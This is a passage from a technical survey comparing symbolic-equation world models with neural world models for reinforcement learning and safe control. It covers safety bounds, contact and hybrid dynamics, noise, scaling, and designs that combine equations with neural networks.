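Here δ is the allowed probability that the sample of starting states is misleading, and the square root is the corresponding margin. The experiments used 1,000 trajectories for calibration, 2,000 starts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these settings, the guarantee cannot exceed 83%, even if every start passes. A guarantee of 99% is possible, for example with α and δ at 0.003, but would take about 200,000 starts. The extra starts require only computing time, because the check runs in the model. A smaller α also widens the margins, so fewer starts may pass.

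The theorem assumes that the margins hold with probability 1 − α from every individual start. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average across starts. With a 90% average, the margins could always hold from nine starts out of ten and never from the tenth. Subtracting α from the first factor instead of multiplying it by 1 − α fixes this. The guarantee then requires only average coverage, and its maximum falls only from 82.9% to 82.6%. The loss is larger when many starts fail the check.

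On the cart-pole, ReCORS provided a high-probability guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds in its version of the task. No competing method's policy had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. The guarantee applies only to the policy that produced the calibration trajectories, so changing the policy requires new ones. ReCORS therefore offers no protection during those trajectories, when an exploring agent needs it most.

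### Bounds based on smoothness

Other methods extend the error bound to new states by assuming that the real system is smooth. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If this holds for the model's error, then

error at a new point ≤ error at a recorded point + L · distance

For the pendulum model that uses φ instead of sin φ, the correct L is 1.5. At 2 radians, 1.9 radians from the nearest data, the error bound is 1.5 × 1.9 = 2.85 radians per second. The actual error is 0.82, so the bound is loose but valid.

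L is hard to find. Within 0.1 radians of upright, the error changes so slowly that an estimate from data there gives an L of about 0.004. The resulting bound at 2 radians is less than 0.01, about a hundred times too small. An engineer therefore has to get L from physical knowledge or from data that cover the whole region, as in the method of Selim and colleagues. Dry friction and collisions cause sudden jumps, for which no finite L is valid.

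A Gaussian process makes a similar assumption in statistical form. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family of functions, and the user's choice of family determines how quickly the function can vary. Each prediction comes with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data. The error bound is a multiple of this standard deviation, so it widens in unfamiliar states. But if the real function varies faster than the chosen family allows, the standard deviation is too small and the bound can fail.

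### Keeping several candidate models

An agent can also start with several candidate models instead of committing to a single formula. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), each candidate consists of differential equations and a set of permitted actions, with a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that those actions are safe in that model. At every step, the agent may take only actions that are safe in all the remaining candidates. It then discards every candidate that is inconsistent with the observed result. Discarding candidates usually makes more actions available.

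If one candidate model describes the environment accurately, the agent never enters an unsafe state, even if it does not know which candidate that is. In an active version of the algorithm, the agent sometimes prefers actions whose results will rule out a model. If every state has a safe action that exposes a given wrong model, the probability that the agent has discarded that model approaches 1 over time.

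For the pendulum, the candidates could be the formulas with φ and sin φ. At 1 radian, their predictions differ by 0.12 radians per second. With velocity noise of 0.01, a single transition at that angle would normally rule out the wrong one. Until the agent reaches larger angles, it has to choose actions that are safe under both. The formulas from a genetic programming search are natural candidates, but they all fit the same data and may share the same mistake.

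Fulton and Platzer tested the method on adaptive cruise control, where an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration in each episode. The agent never crashed in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that used one model crashed 204 times and earned less reward. The true model was among the candidates, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test its main assumption.

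If no candidate model is accurate, observations may eventually rule out all of them. In the published pseudocode, every action then counts as safe, because no models are left to check it against. A real system would need to switch to a cautious backup controller. The switch can still come too late, because a monitor detects a wrong model only after the system has departed from it. The agent must then still be far enough from danger for the backup to recover.

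Some wrong models may also never be ruled out. In one of Fulton and Platzer's examples, an agent can reset a variable x to 0 or 1, and the candidate models include dx/dt = 0 and dx/dt = x. An agent that always chooses 0 never sees them differ. This does not make the agent unsafe, but it has to keep obeying the restrictions of both models.

### World models for open-ended environments

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs about models as a basis for AI safety in general. It combines a world model, a mathematical safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Ideally, humans could inspect the world model, and the paper ranks a causal model that experts have fully audited above a trained black-box simulator. It also gives the same kind of bound as VELM's theorem, in which the guarantee shrinks with every step at which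 the model might be wrong. Critics object that nobody can build an adequate model of an open-ended environment. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. For example, proving that a synthesised DNA sequence is harmless would require biological knowledge that does not yet exist. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model can allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting it exactly. A co-author's defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that the model only has to include what really happens, and that a monitor can switch to a backup system when observations contradict it. A commenter on that post asked how anyone could construct such a model of human psychology.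 An engineer can test a cart-pole model's error bound because the state is four measurable numbers. Human behaviour has no comparable list of variables, and a model that allows for everything people might do may be too broad to support a useful proof.

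## Where do equation models fall behind neural models?

Equation models fall behind neural models on systems with many variables, sudden contacts, camera images or random behaviour. The evidence is mostly indirect, because neural agents have solved many such tasks while few researchers have tried equation models on them. Neural models also struggle with some of these features, especially contact.

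### The size of the search

The number of possible formulas grows extremely fast with their length. Suppose a search may use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and has five inputs, like the cart-pole's four state variables and its push. A tree with n operators then has n + 1 leaves, and the number of such trees is

Cₙ · 4ⁿ · 5ⁿ⁺¹

where Cₙ, the nth Catalan number, counts the possible tree shapes. This gives 200,000 trees with three operators, 672 million with five and about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ with ten. A computer that tested a million formulas per second would need 27,000 years to try all the trees with ten operators. Many of them are duplicates, such as x + v and v + x, but sines and adjustable constants would add far more than the duplicates remove.

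Larger machines have more inputs, and their laws are also longer. A seven-joint arm has 21 inputs (seven angles, seven velocities and seven torques), which multiplies the number of ten-operator trees by about seven million. Its law of motion looks short only in matrix notation:

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) = τ

Here q holds the joint angles, q̇ and q̈ are their velocities and accelerations, and τ holds the torques. M describes the arm's inertia, C describes the forces that arise when several joints move at once, and g describes gravity. To predict the accelerations, a model has to invert M, a 7 × 7 matrix whose entries change with the angles. The full formula for the inverse contains a determinant with up to 5,040 products of seven entries each. The cart-pole's quotient comes from the same calculation with a 2 × 2 matrix.

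SINDy avoids the search over trees, but its library also grows with the number of inputs. With n inputs, a library of all polynomial terms up to third degree has (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 columns. A neural network whose first layer has 200 units has 200n weights in that layer.

| Inputs | Example | Cubic library | First-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | cart-pole with its push | 56 | 1,000 |
| 21 | seven-joint arm | 2,024 | 4,200 |
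| 60 | a larger robot | 39,711 | 12,000 |
| 348 | the humanoid in the RAMPS experiments, without actions | 7,145,775 | 69,600 |

With 60 inputs, every equation has 39,711 unknown coefficients, and ordinary least squares needs at least that many transitions for a unique answer. A sparsity penalty reduces the number of transitions needed, but a large library also contains many nearly identical columns, which make the coefficients unreliable.

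No known algorithm finds the best formula quickly in every case. In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved that an algorithm that always did so in polynomial time would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof starts from a problem in this class, which is to decide whether given numbers, each used any number of times, can add up to a target. With 6, 10 and 15, the target 31 is possible and 29 is not. This becomes a symbolic regression problem if the dataset has a single row, with the numbers as inputs and the target as output, and formulas may use only addition. A formula with zero error then exists exactly when the numbers can add up to the target. The result still holds if formulas may include a free constant, because adding a row of zeros to the dataset forces that constant to be zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression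 is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) criticises this proof as limited and gives another, which represents all possible formulas as a graph.

The NP-hardness of symbolic regression concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the laws of real machines are hard to find. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard, but networks are easier to fit in practice because they only need good weights, and gradient descent can improve all the weights in small steps. Gradient descent can also tune a formula's constants, but not its structure. Replacing a sine with a product changes the output everywhere, and the error of one structure is a poor guide to the error of similar structures. Virgolin and Pissis note that existing exact algorithms search only a small subset of all formulas.

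Derner and colleagues are more optimistic about large systems. They write that computing time grows only linearly with the number of variables, from about three minutes per search for a system with one state variable to 20 minutes for their walking robot. But every search ran for a fixed 30,000 generations, and finding a good formula may take much more or less time than that.

They also report that, for most of the robot's variables, formulas learned from 5,000 transitions were hardly better than those learned from 100, and they take this as a sign of data efficiency. But the search allowed at most ten terms per formula, each a tree no more than five levels deep, so the formulas may have been too simple to benefit from the extra data.

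### Contact, friction and impacts

A robot's motion changes abruptly when a foot lands or a gripper closes. *HALO* (2026) describes the standard model of a legged robot, which consists of smooth equations for the motion between impacts, a surface in state space where contact occurs, and a rule for how the state jumps there. An equation model has to learn all three.

A single smooth formula can only approximate a sudden switch with a gradual change. Sliding friction, for example, has roughly constant strength and opposes the motion, so it follows sign(v), which jumps from −1 to 1 as the velocity v passes zero. For velocities spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best cubic approximation is 2.81v − 2.19v³. At v = 0.1 it gives 0.28 instead of 1. At v = 0 it gives no friction, so the model predicts that the lightest push will move a heavy box, when a real one would stay still.

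Impacts are even harder to model. For example, a simulation with 50 steps per second might include a ball that falls from a height of one metre and keeps 80% of its speed when it bounces. In free flight, gravity changes the ball's velocity by about 0.2 metres per second at each step. The first bounce changes it by 8 metres per second in a single step. The next bounce comes about 36 steps later, so the data contain few examples of bounces, which are the most important events.

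A model that has learned the bounce correctly can still get its timing wrong. If it places the floor one millimetre too low, it puts about one bounce in 90 in the wrong time step, since the ball covers 89 millimetres per step. The average error hardly changes, but the error bound ε has to cover the worst case, so it rises to 8 metres per second, and a safety proof that relies on it becomes useless.

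Equations work well when the user already knows where the dynamics switch. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Robotic Friction Learning via Symbolic Regression*, measured friction in two joints of a real KUKA arm, moving one joint at a time at constant speed. They gave the search both the velocity and its sign as inputs. On one joint, the best formula had an average error of 0.033 newton-metres, compared with 0.134 for a standard friction model with separate constants for each direction. Each search took less than two minutes. However, these formulas describe only the friction, and the method assumes the rest of the arm's dynamics are known.

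When the switch is unknown, a method has to divide the data into regimes and find an equation for each. *Model selection for hybrid dynamical systems via sparse regression* (Mangan, Askham and colleagues, 2018) introduced Hybrid-SINDy to do this. Hybrid-SINDy groups each recorded state with the states most similar to it and runs SINDy on each group with several thresholds. It tests the resulting equations on separate data, keeps those with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity, and counts how often each form appears across the groups. The most frequent forms should describe the true regimes.

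The main test of Hybrid-SINDy was a hopper, a mass on a spring that bounces on the ground. Let y be its height divided by the length of the relaxed spring. The simulated acceleration was 11 − 10y while the spring was compressed and −1 in flight. Hybrid-SINDy found both equations, but it also produced wrong equations with large coefficients at all four switches between compression and flight, because groups of data points near a switch include points from both regimes.

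A flaw in the simulated hopper makes its switch from flight to ground contact more abrupt than a real hopper's. The paper first gives the physical law correctly, but its rescaled version reverses gravity while the spring is compressed. The correct acceleration during compression would be 9 − 10y, which equals −1 at touchdown, the same as in flight. In the simulation, the acceleration jumps from −1 to 1 at touchdown.

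Mangan and colleagues also used nearly perfect data. The positions and velocities had noise of one millionth, and the accelerations were exact. They acknowledge that their method, Hybrid-SINDy, needs enough data from every regime, measurements of all the important variables, and coordinates in which the equations are short. The most serious gap for an agent is that Hybrid-SINDy labels past data by regime but does not predict the next switch.

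*Amortized Equation Discovery in Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Liu, Magliacane and colleagues, 2024) fills this gap with a method called AMORE. It learns the equations and the regimes together, so all the data from one regime help to fit its equation. A small neural network predicts the next regime from the current state, the current regime and how long that regime has lasted. For the hopper, AMORE recovered −1 in flight and 11.03 − 10.08y in compression, so its data contained the same reversed gravity.

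The table shows the share of time steps that each method assigned to the right regime. GRASS is a neural model of switching systems and produces no equations.

| Data | Hybrid-SINDy | GRASS | AMORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 71% | not tested | 99% |
| Disease outbreaks in a school | 54% | not tested | 73% |
| Colliding particles | 41% | 73% | 74% |
| Salsa dancers (real video) | 33% | 58% | 58% |

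For the particles and the dancers, AMORE used an extension that lets objects influence one another. Its multi-step forecast errors were about 2% to 4% lower than those of GRASS. Using equations therefore did not reduce accuracy here, although both methods did poorly on the dancers, the only real data among the four datasets.

Other recent methods recover the boundary between regimes explicitly. In *Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations*, Iwasaki, Teng and colleagues (2025) alternate between assigning data points to regimes and refitting a polynomial equation for each regime. They then describe the boundary with another polynomial. They tested the method on simulated oscillators.

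In *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems*, Murari, Budd and colleagues (2026) look for the boundary first. They estimate the rates of change along each trajectory, pick out the largest jumps, and fit a plane through the states where these occur. They then train a neural network whose output can jump only at that plane. On a three-variable model of the ice ages and an oscillator with dry friction, the network predicted better than smooth neural models that had about ten times as many weights. The method covers systems in which forces jump but the state does not, like the friction oscillator, so it would not cover a bouncing ball, whose velocity jumps.

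All of these systems are much simpler than a walking robot. A robot with four feet, each of which can be in the air, sticking or sliding, has 3⁴ = 81 regimes. Each regime needs enough data to fit its own equations, and some occur only when the robot is about to fall.

Contact is also difficult for neural models. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, varied only the contact stiffness in a simple simulation. Greater stiffness made training much less reliable, worsened predictions in new situations and increased the data needed. Hochlehnert and Sæmundsson (2021), in *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks*, write that ordinary networks can approximate contact but typically need large amounts of data and often predict poorly over long rollouts.

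Built-in physics helps networks a great deal. ContactNets (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) learns the distance between two bodies, which changes smoothly, and derives the impact from it. Sixty seconds of real data were enough for it to predict impacts and sticking realistically. An ordinary network has the practical advantage that nobody has to count the regimes in advance. It learns a steep but continuous transition, which is wrong near the switch between regimes but often good enough elsewhere.

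### Images and hidden variables

Equation models are hard to learn from camera images because they relate named quantities, such as angle and velocity, and an image contains only pixel values. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. At 20 minutes per search, finding a formula for each number would take about 170 days on a single processor core, and the formulas would be of little use. In a pole-balancing task, for example, a pixel turns dark in the next frame if the edge of the pole passes over it. Predicting this requires the pole's angle and velocity, and the angle is a complicated function of thousands of pixels.

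Neural world models learn an encoder that produces the model's variables. In the equation studies, people do this work themselves. Gorodetskiy and colleagues describe their handwritten conversion function as a replacement for the encoder. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) outlines one alternative, in which a neural network finds the variables and sparse regression finds the equations.

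Sensors other than cameras can also miss part of the state. Kamienny and Lamprier point out that if the cart-pole's observations left out a velocity, its equations would have to include derivatives. In general, they write, equations get shorter as the state includes more variables.

The rotating cylinder is a more extreme case. The state of the surrounding fluid is infinite-dimensional, and the simulator approximates it with thousands of numbers. Zolman and colleagues gave the agent only two, the lift on the cylinder and an estimate of how fast the lift changes. They chose these because earlier research had shown that the pair can describe the flow around an uncontrolled cylinder. For a less familiar flow, an engineer might not know which two numbers to measure.

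The force from a worn joint or a metal damper can depend on whether the load is rising or falling, an effect called hysteresis. *A unified framework for equation discovery and dynamic prediction of hysteretic systems* (2025) uses a hidden variable to represent the effect of past loading, which no sensor measures. The method first estimates this variable over time, then runs symbolic regression on the smoothed estimate to find a formula for how it changes. This works because an engineer already knows that one such variable exists. DreamerV3 carries a learned memory from step to step, so it can represent hidden variables that nobody has identified.

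### Noise and randomness

Sensor noise affects both kinds of model, but it does more harm to methods that need rates of change. The usual estimate of a rate is the difference between the next and the previous reading, divided by 2h, where h is the time between readings. If the noise in each reading has standard deviation σ, the error in this estimate has standard deviation σ/(√2 h). For an angle measured 50 times per second with σ = 0.01 radians, the error's standard deviation is 0.35 radians per second.

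Methods that look for switches need the difference between two successive rates, which is noisier than a single rate. In the analysis by Murari and colleagues, the noise in this difference also grows with the square root of the number of variables d. For the simple estimate above, the noise is about σ√d/h. With the same noise in every variable, this is 0.7 for two variables and 3.9 for 60. In their friction oscillator, the acceleration jumps by 1 when the mass changes direction. A jump of that size would barely stand out from the noise with two variables and would be hidden by it with 60. Smoothing the data reduces the noise but also blurs the jump. When the system crosses a boundary slowly, noisy readings also leave it unclear for longer which side it is on.

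Fitting the next state avoids having to estimate rates of change, but noise in the inputs still biases the coefficients. If the recorded angles have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians and the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, least squares underestimates the angle's coefficient by about 8%. A neural network trained on the same data learns the same bias.

Mangan and colleagues give a bound on how noise affects the first least-squares step of SINDy. If ε here stands for the relative noise level and κ for the condition number of the library (a measure of how similar its columns are), the relative error of the coefficients is at most

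Cκε / (1 − Cκε)

where the constant C depends on the library, and Cκε must be below 1. The product κε predicted well where SINDy began to fail in each regime of the hopper. But the limit was about 1,000 times higher in flight than in compression, and they could only partly explain the difference. A user therefore cannot calculate in advance how much noise a new system will tolerate.

Randomness in the environment itself is a separate problem. Most symbolic regression tools return one deterministic formula, and a formula fitted by squared error predicts the average outcome. Suppose a ball hits a peg and rolls 10 centimetres to the left or right with equal probability. The average displacement is zero, so the formula predicts that the ball stays in the middle, where it never ends up.

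The networks in PETS output a variance as well as a mean, so they at least predict a wide spread. DreamerV3 samples its latent state from a learned distribution and can represent the two outcomes separately. An ensemble of equations can't replace either method, because if every member predicts the average accurately, their predictions agree and the ensemble shows little uncertainty, even when the two outcomes are equally likely. A user could fit a second formula to the squared errors of the first, but this would give only a variance, not two separate outcomes.

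### Fitting equations one at a time

Gorodetskiy and colleagues write that their method cannot handle high-dimensional problems that do not break down into simpler ones, such as those involving a seven-joint arm or a humanoid. Their transformer can also process only a limited number of transitions at once, because each one adds to the computation required. An agent that has collected 100,000 transitions must therefore fit its model to a small sample of them.

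When new data arrive, the transformer also generates every formula from scratch, whereas a neural network continues training from its current weights. This matters less for SINDy, which is quick to refit. A genetic programming search could start from its previous population.

Kamienny and Lamprier think the number of outputs is a bigger obstacle for symbolic regression than the number of inputs. They cite good benchmark results on datasets with up to 124 inputs, but each of those datasets has a single output. They suggest searching for the outputs' equations in parallel, which saves time but keeps the searches separate.

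Searching for each variable's formula separately makes it hard to train equation models for long rollouts. A neural model predicts every variable from the start, so developers can train it on its errors after ten steps. A symbolic regression tool searching for the cart-pole's formula for ω′ cannot run the model for ten steps until it also has formulas for the other three variables. It therefore scores each candidate on a single step, where a small bias looks harmless. Kamienny and Lamprier list learning from several steps and starting from a known expression among the features symbolic regression still lacks.

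### What neural models have achieved

Neural agents have learned tasks that involve images, physical contact and hundreds of variables. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks using the same settings. One was finding diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build tools. Finding them requires a long series of intermediate steps. DreamerV3 learned to do it using small images and a list of the items it carried, without any examples from human players.

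TD-MPC2 learned 104 control tasks using the same settings for all of them. One of the hardest involves a simulated dog with 223 observed variables and 38 controls, whose feet constantly make and break contact with the ground. Hansen and colleagues also trained one network with 317 million weights to perform 80 tasks with different robot bodies. MRS.Q has since outperformed TD-MPC2.

Newer world models learn mostly from recordings. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned a model of Minecraft from videos of human players, trained its policy inside that model, and then found diamonds in the game without having practiced in it. Assran and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how real robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories that did not appear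 in the recordings.

No equation model has been tested on anything comparable, and direct comparisons on large systems are rare. The largest so far is Derner and colleagues' prediction test on a walking robot, in which the formulas predicted the angles clearly better than ordinary neural networks did and the velocities about as well. The closest thing to a test of control is the RAMPS study, in which VELM failed to train stably on the robots. The study tested VELM as a whole, including its shield, so the failure does not show that the equations were at fault.

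### The costs of neural models

Neural models need a lot of data to achieve this range. DreamerV3 used 100 million steps in Minecraft, which is about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. Collecting that much data is possible in a simulator but impractical on most robots. Pre-training on video reduces the robot data needed for a new task, but V-JEPA 2 still used 62 hours of it, while Derner and colleagues needed only five seconds of data for their real pendulum.

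Neural models also drift over long rollouts, and a policy trained in one can learn to exploit its errors. Using an ensemble to detect when the agent reaches unfamiliar states does not always work. In Kamienny and Lamprier's toy problem, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were too poor to guide exploration.

Equation models can fail in the same ways, as Zolman and colleagues' diverging simulations and failed cylinder runs showed. With a formula, however, an engineer can sometimes find the fault before the agent encounters it. When Scholl and colleagues allowed division in their friction formulas, PySR returned some formulas that fitted every measurement but became infinite between measurements. The researchers noticed this without extensive numerical tests and removed division from the list of operators.

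## Can equations and neural networks be combined in one model?

A model can combine equations with a neural network in several ways. The network can correct equations an engineer already knows, turn camera images into variables for the equations, or supply the data that a search uses to find a formula. A language model, itself a neural network, can also write the environment's rules as a program. These designs differ in how much of the finished model a person can read and how much a proof can cover.

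| Design | What training finds | What a person can read | What a proof can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics plus a correction | the part that the physics leaves out | the physics, and the correction if it is a formula | the whole model, in measured variables |
| Neural encoder plus sparse equations | the encoder and the coefficients | the equations, but not what their variables mean | rollouts in the compressed space |
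| Formula fitted to a trained network | a network, then a formula that imitates it | the formula | the formula, but not the network |
| Program written by a language model | the rules, and sometimes their weights | each rule | the program, if its inputs are correct |

### Known physics plus a learned correction

Engineers usually know the law of motion for a rigid robot arm, given earlier in matrix notation. This rigid-body equation leaves out effects such as friction and stretching cables. A hybrid model keeps the known equation and learns only the remaining error:

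motor torque = rigid-body torque + learned correction

Mower and colleagues note that this error is usually much smoother than the full dynamics. They used PySR, SINDy-style regression, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Each learned the whole torque in one version and only the correction in another, which made six methods. A seventh used PySR to fit the error that remained after the SINDy correction.

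The first test used a simulated Franka arm with seven joints, in which the known physics lacked only friction proportional to velocity. On new trajectories, the five symbolic methods had relative errors of at most 0.4%. They estimated the first joint's friction coefficient as 6.72, close to the true 6.75. The network that learned only the correction had errors between 24% and 99%.

A general weakness of neural networks would not explain such a large gap. The correct answer was one multiplication per joint, and the network fitted its ten training trajectories fairly well, so it had overfitted. The methods that learned the whole torque also had help from the known physics. Their inputs included the inertia, coupling and gravity torques, so they only had to add these up and include friction.

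The second test used recordings from a real seven-joint WAM arm, with three one-minute trajectories for training and one for testing. The table gives the relative error on the test trajectory.

| Joint | PySR, whole torque | PySR, correction | Network, whole torque | Network, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
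| 4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.28 |

PySR's formulas did better than the networks on every joint. The SINDy models had the lowest training errors, but their test errors ranged from 4 to 60. Learning only the correction hardly helped any of the methods, and it made PySR worse on five joints.

The formulas suggest why. For the fifth joint, PySR's correction was 0.148 times the velocity, minus the gravity torque. Subtracting the gravity torque cancels what the known physics added, and the corrections for the first and third joints do the same. An engineer who reads these formulas would check the gravity part of the physics model. A network could learn the same cancellation, but it would be hard to notice in its weights.

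The hybrid design is also better suited to predicting motion. All these formulas compute a torque from a motion, so an agent has to solve them for the accelerations before it can predict the next state. PySR's whole-torque formulas cannot be solved this way because they all leave out the accelerations of the fourth, fifth and seventh joints. In the hybrid, the rigid-body equation supplies the missing inertia. The correction for the first joint subtracts 1 kg·m² of inertia, however, so an engineer would have to check that the arm's inertia still makes physical sense in every pose. Mower and colleagues tested only torque predictions, so nobody knows how well an agent would act with these models.

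When the correction is a formula, the hybrid is an ordinary equation model, so the same verification methods apply. A neural correction is harder to verify, but the designer can cap the network's output at some value c and add c to the error bound ε, so that the proof covers anything the network might return. This works only if the physics already explains nearly everything, since a large ε makes the proof fail.

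### Sparse equations behind a neural encoder

SINDy's library grows too quickly for a fluid simulation with hundreds of variables. Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Efficient Data-driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems*, therefore compress the variables first. One encoder network reduces the observed state to a few numbers, and another does the same for the actions. Sparse equations predict the next compressed state, and a decoder network expands it into a full prediction. Training adjusts the networks and the equations together to minimise

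prediction error + λ₁ · reconstruction error + λ₂ · (sum of absolute coefficients)

The reconstruction error measures how much of the state and action the compression loses. The last term encourages sparse equations. PPO, which also served as the baseline, then trains mostly in this model, with four or nine rounds of simulated training for each real one.

The first task is to calm a one-dimensional flow that obeys the Burgers equation, using eight actuators. The agent observes either all 256 values of the flow or only 48 of them, and the encoder compresses the observation to two values. The second task is to steer a two-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations by controlling the fluid's speed along its top edge, and the agent observes 882 values. Rewards are negative, so rewards closer to zero are better.

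| Task | Method | Real steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 256 values | PPO | 12,000 | −8.5 |
| | equations, 4 simulated rounds per real one | 2,400 | −17.2 |
| | equations, 9 simulated rounds per real one | 1,200 | −17.2 |
| Burgers, 48 values | PPO | 12,000 | −85.4 |
| | equations, 4 simulated rounds per real one | 2,400 | −52.0 |
| | equations, 9 simulated rounds per real one | 1,200 | −82.5 |
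| Navier–Stokes | PPO | 97,280 | −24.9 |
| | equations, state compressed to 6 numbers | 19,456 | −3.6 |
| | equations, state compressed to 3 numbers | 19,456 | −60.1 |

The method needed 5 to 10 times fewer real steps than the PPO baseline. On Navier–Stokes, it also earned a much better reward. PPO did worse in that comparison than in the benchmark's own publication, but the equation agent beat the published scores too. When all 256 Burgers values were available, PPO's final policy was clearly better. Training failed with 14 simulated rounds per real one because the model had too little real data.

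Despite the savings, the equation agents did worse than PPO in new conditions. Wolf and colleagues tested the Burgers agents with a hundredth of the original viscosity and a much larger starting wave. After the first second of control, the equation agents' penalties were 5 to 13 times as large as PPO's. The encoder had not been trained on such waves, so it compressed them poorly, and the sparse equations could not correct for that.

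The equations are short but hard to interpret. The better Navier–Stokes model has 29 printed terms in six equations, while its networks and equations together have about 151,000 parameters. The printed version also leaves out every coefficient below 0.15, which the agent's model keeps. The four Burgers models have four different sets of equations. In one of them, the second variable follows

z₂′ = 0.310z₁³ − 0.454z₁²z₂ + 0.655z₁z₂² + 0.426z₂³

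and in another, its equation includes a linear term and the action.

The equations differ partly because the encoder learns its own coordinates. Suppose an encoder for the pendulum produced a = φ + ω and b = φ − ω instead of the angle φ and velocity ω. These contain the same information, but gravity would now appear in both equations as the sine of (a + b)/2, which a library with only sin a and sin b could not express. A reader also could no longer compare one coefficient with the known strength of gravity.

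Each set of Burgers equations uses only one of the two numbers available for the compressed action, so a single number seems to be enough to coordinate all eight actuators.

### world2vec

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, try to make the compressed variables correspond more closely to the real state. Their encoder turns three successive camera images into a list z of 32 or 128 numbers. A second network f predicts how fast this list changes, and the model takes a step of length Δt by Euler's method:

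z′ = z + Δt · f(z, a)

The model is trained so that its rollouts of 10 to 40 steps match the encodings of the images that followed. With this objective alone, the encoder could make every prediction perfect but useless by returning the same numbers for every image. An extra term in the objective prevents this by spreading the encodings out.

The main measure is rollout consistency, the share of variance in the encodings that the model predicts one second ahead. The table gives its average over three tasks, along with the reward on each task out of a maximum of 1,000. LeWM is an earlier model that also learns without rewards. The two versions of world2vec differ in how they spread out their encodings.

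| Model | Parameters | Rollout consistency | Pendulum | Reacher | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 16% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 18 million | 0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec-sigreg | 0.3 million | 96% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec-dcl | 0.3 million | 98% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

World2vec predicts its own encodings far better than the other models predict theirs. Its better version beats DreamerV3 on two tasks and TD-MPC2 on one, but loses badly on the cart-pole. It did much better on that task, scoring about 700 to 850, when the camera images were replaced with 50 numbers computed from the cart's position and the pole's angle. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in learning from images.

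The models learned under very different conditions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 collected up to a million steps of their own experience and received the reward. World2vec learned from 200,000 images recorded under random actions and received no reward, but its planner was given images of the goal. The consistency test also used episodes with random actions, which are more like world2vec's training data than a trained agent's experience. On Reacher, world2vec scored 895 when acting about 8 times per second, while the two reward-trained models acted 25 times per second. At 25 actions per second, the same version of world2vec scored 618, below both.

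High consistency does not guarantee good control either. When Schmidt and colleagues trained LeWM on their own Reacher data, its consistency rose to 95%, but its reward was only 21. They suspect that the planner tries action sequences unlike the random ones in the data, and that LeWM's predictions for those sequences are poor.

None of these control results involves equations, because f is a small neural network. Schmidt and colleagues tested SINDy separately, on 71 chaotic systems without actions or images. A fixed random network mapped each system's few variables to 50 numbers, and the model had to recover the variables and their equations. SINDy's polynomial library had the correct maximum degree for each system.

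SINDy predicted about as well as a neural network in the same role. For the typical system, a linear transformation of the encodings recovered about 70% of the variance in the true variables when the simulation had no noise, and 97% at the highest noise level. The noise helped because it made every variable vary independently.

These percentages do not measure how often SINDy found the right equations. Schmidt and colleagues print the equations for only one system, Sprott A, which they chose from the ten best-predicted systems because its equations agreed most closely across training runs. Sprott A's equations have five terms in three variables. If an encoder mixes the variables linearly, the equations can have up to 30 terms. Schmidt and colleagues undid the mixing by comparing the encodings with the true variables, which an agent with only a camera would not have.

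### Fitting a formula to a trained network

A designer can also train a neural model first and then run symbolic regression on its predictions. The network can supply any number of predictions for any state, without sensor noise. It can also split a hard search for an equation into easier ones. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on simulated particles. A separate part of the network computed the influence of one particle on another, and symbolic regression on that part recovered the force laws.

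Splitting a formula into parts can make the search much smaller. By the earlier count, there are about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ possible trees with ten operators and five inputs. If the network exposes an intermediate value that splits the formula into two halves of five operators each, the search covers only about 2.7 billion trees. In the cart-pole, the shared term q would be a natural intermediate value, and the search would have to find it only once.

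However, the formula learns from the network and not from the environment. Its error is bounded by

error of formula ≤ error of network + difference between formula and network

and more samples from the network reduce only the last part. If the pendulum data covers only angles near upright, the network can still return a million predictions at 2 radians, but they are all guesses. The formula also inherits the network's smoothed version of any sudden jump.

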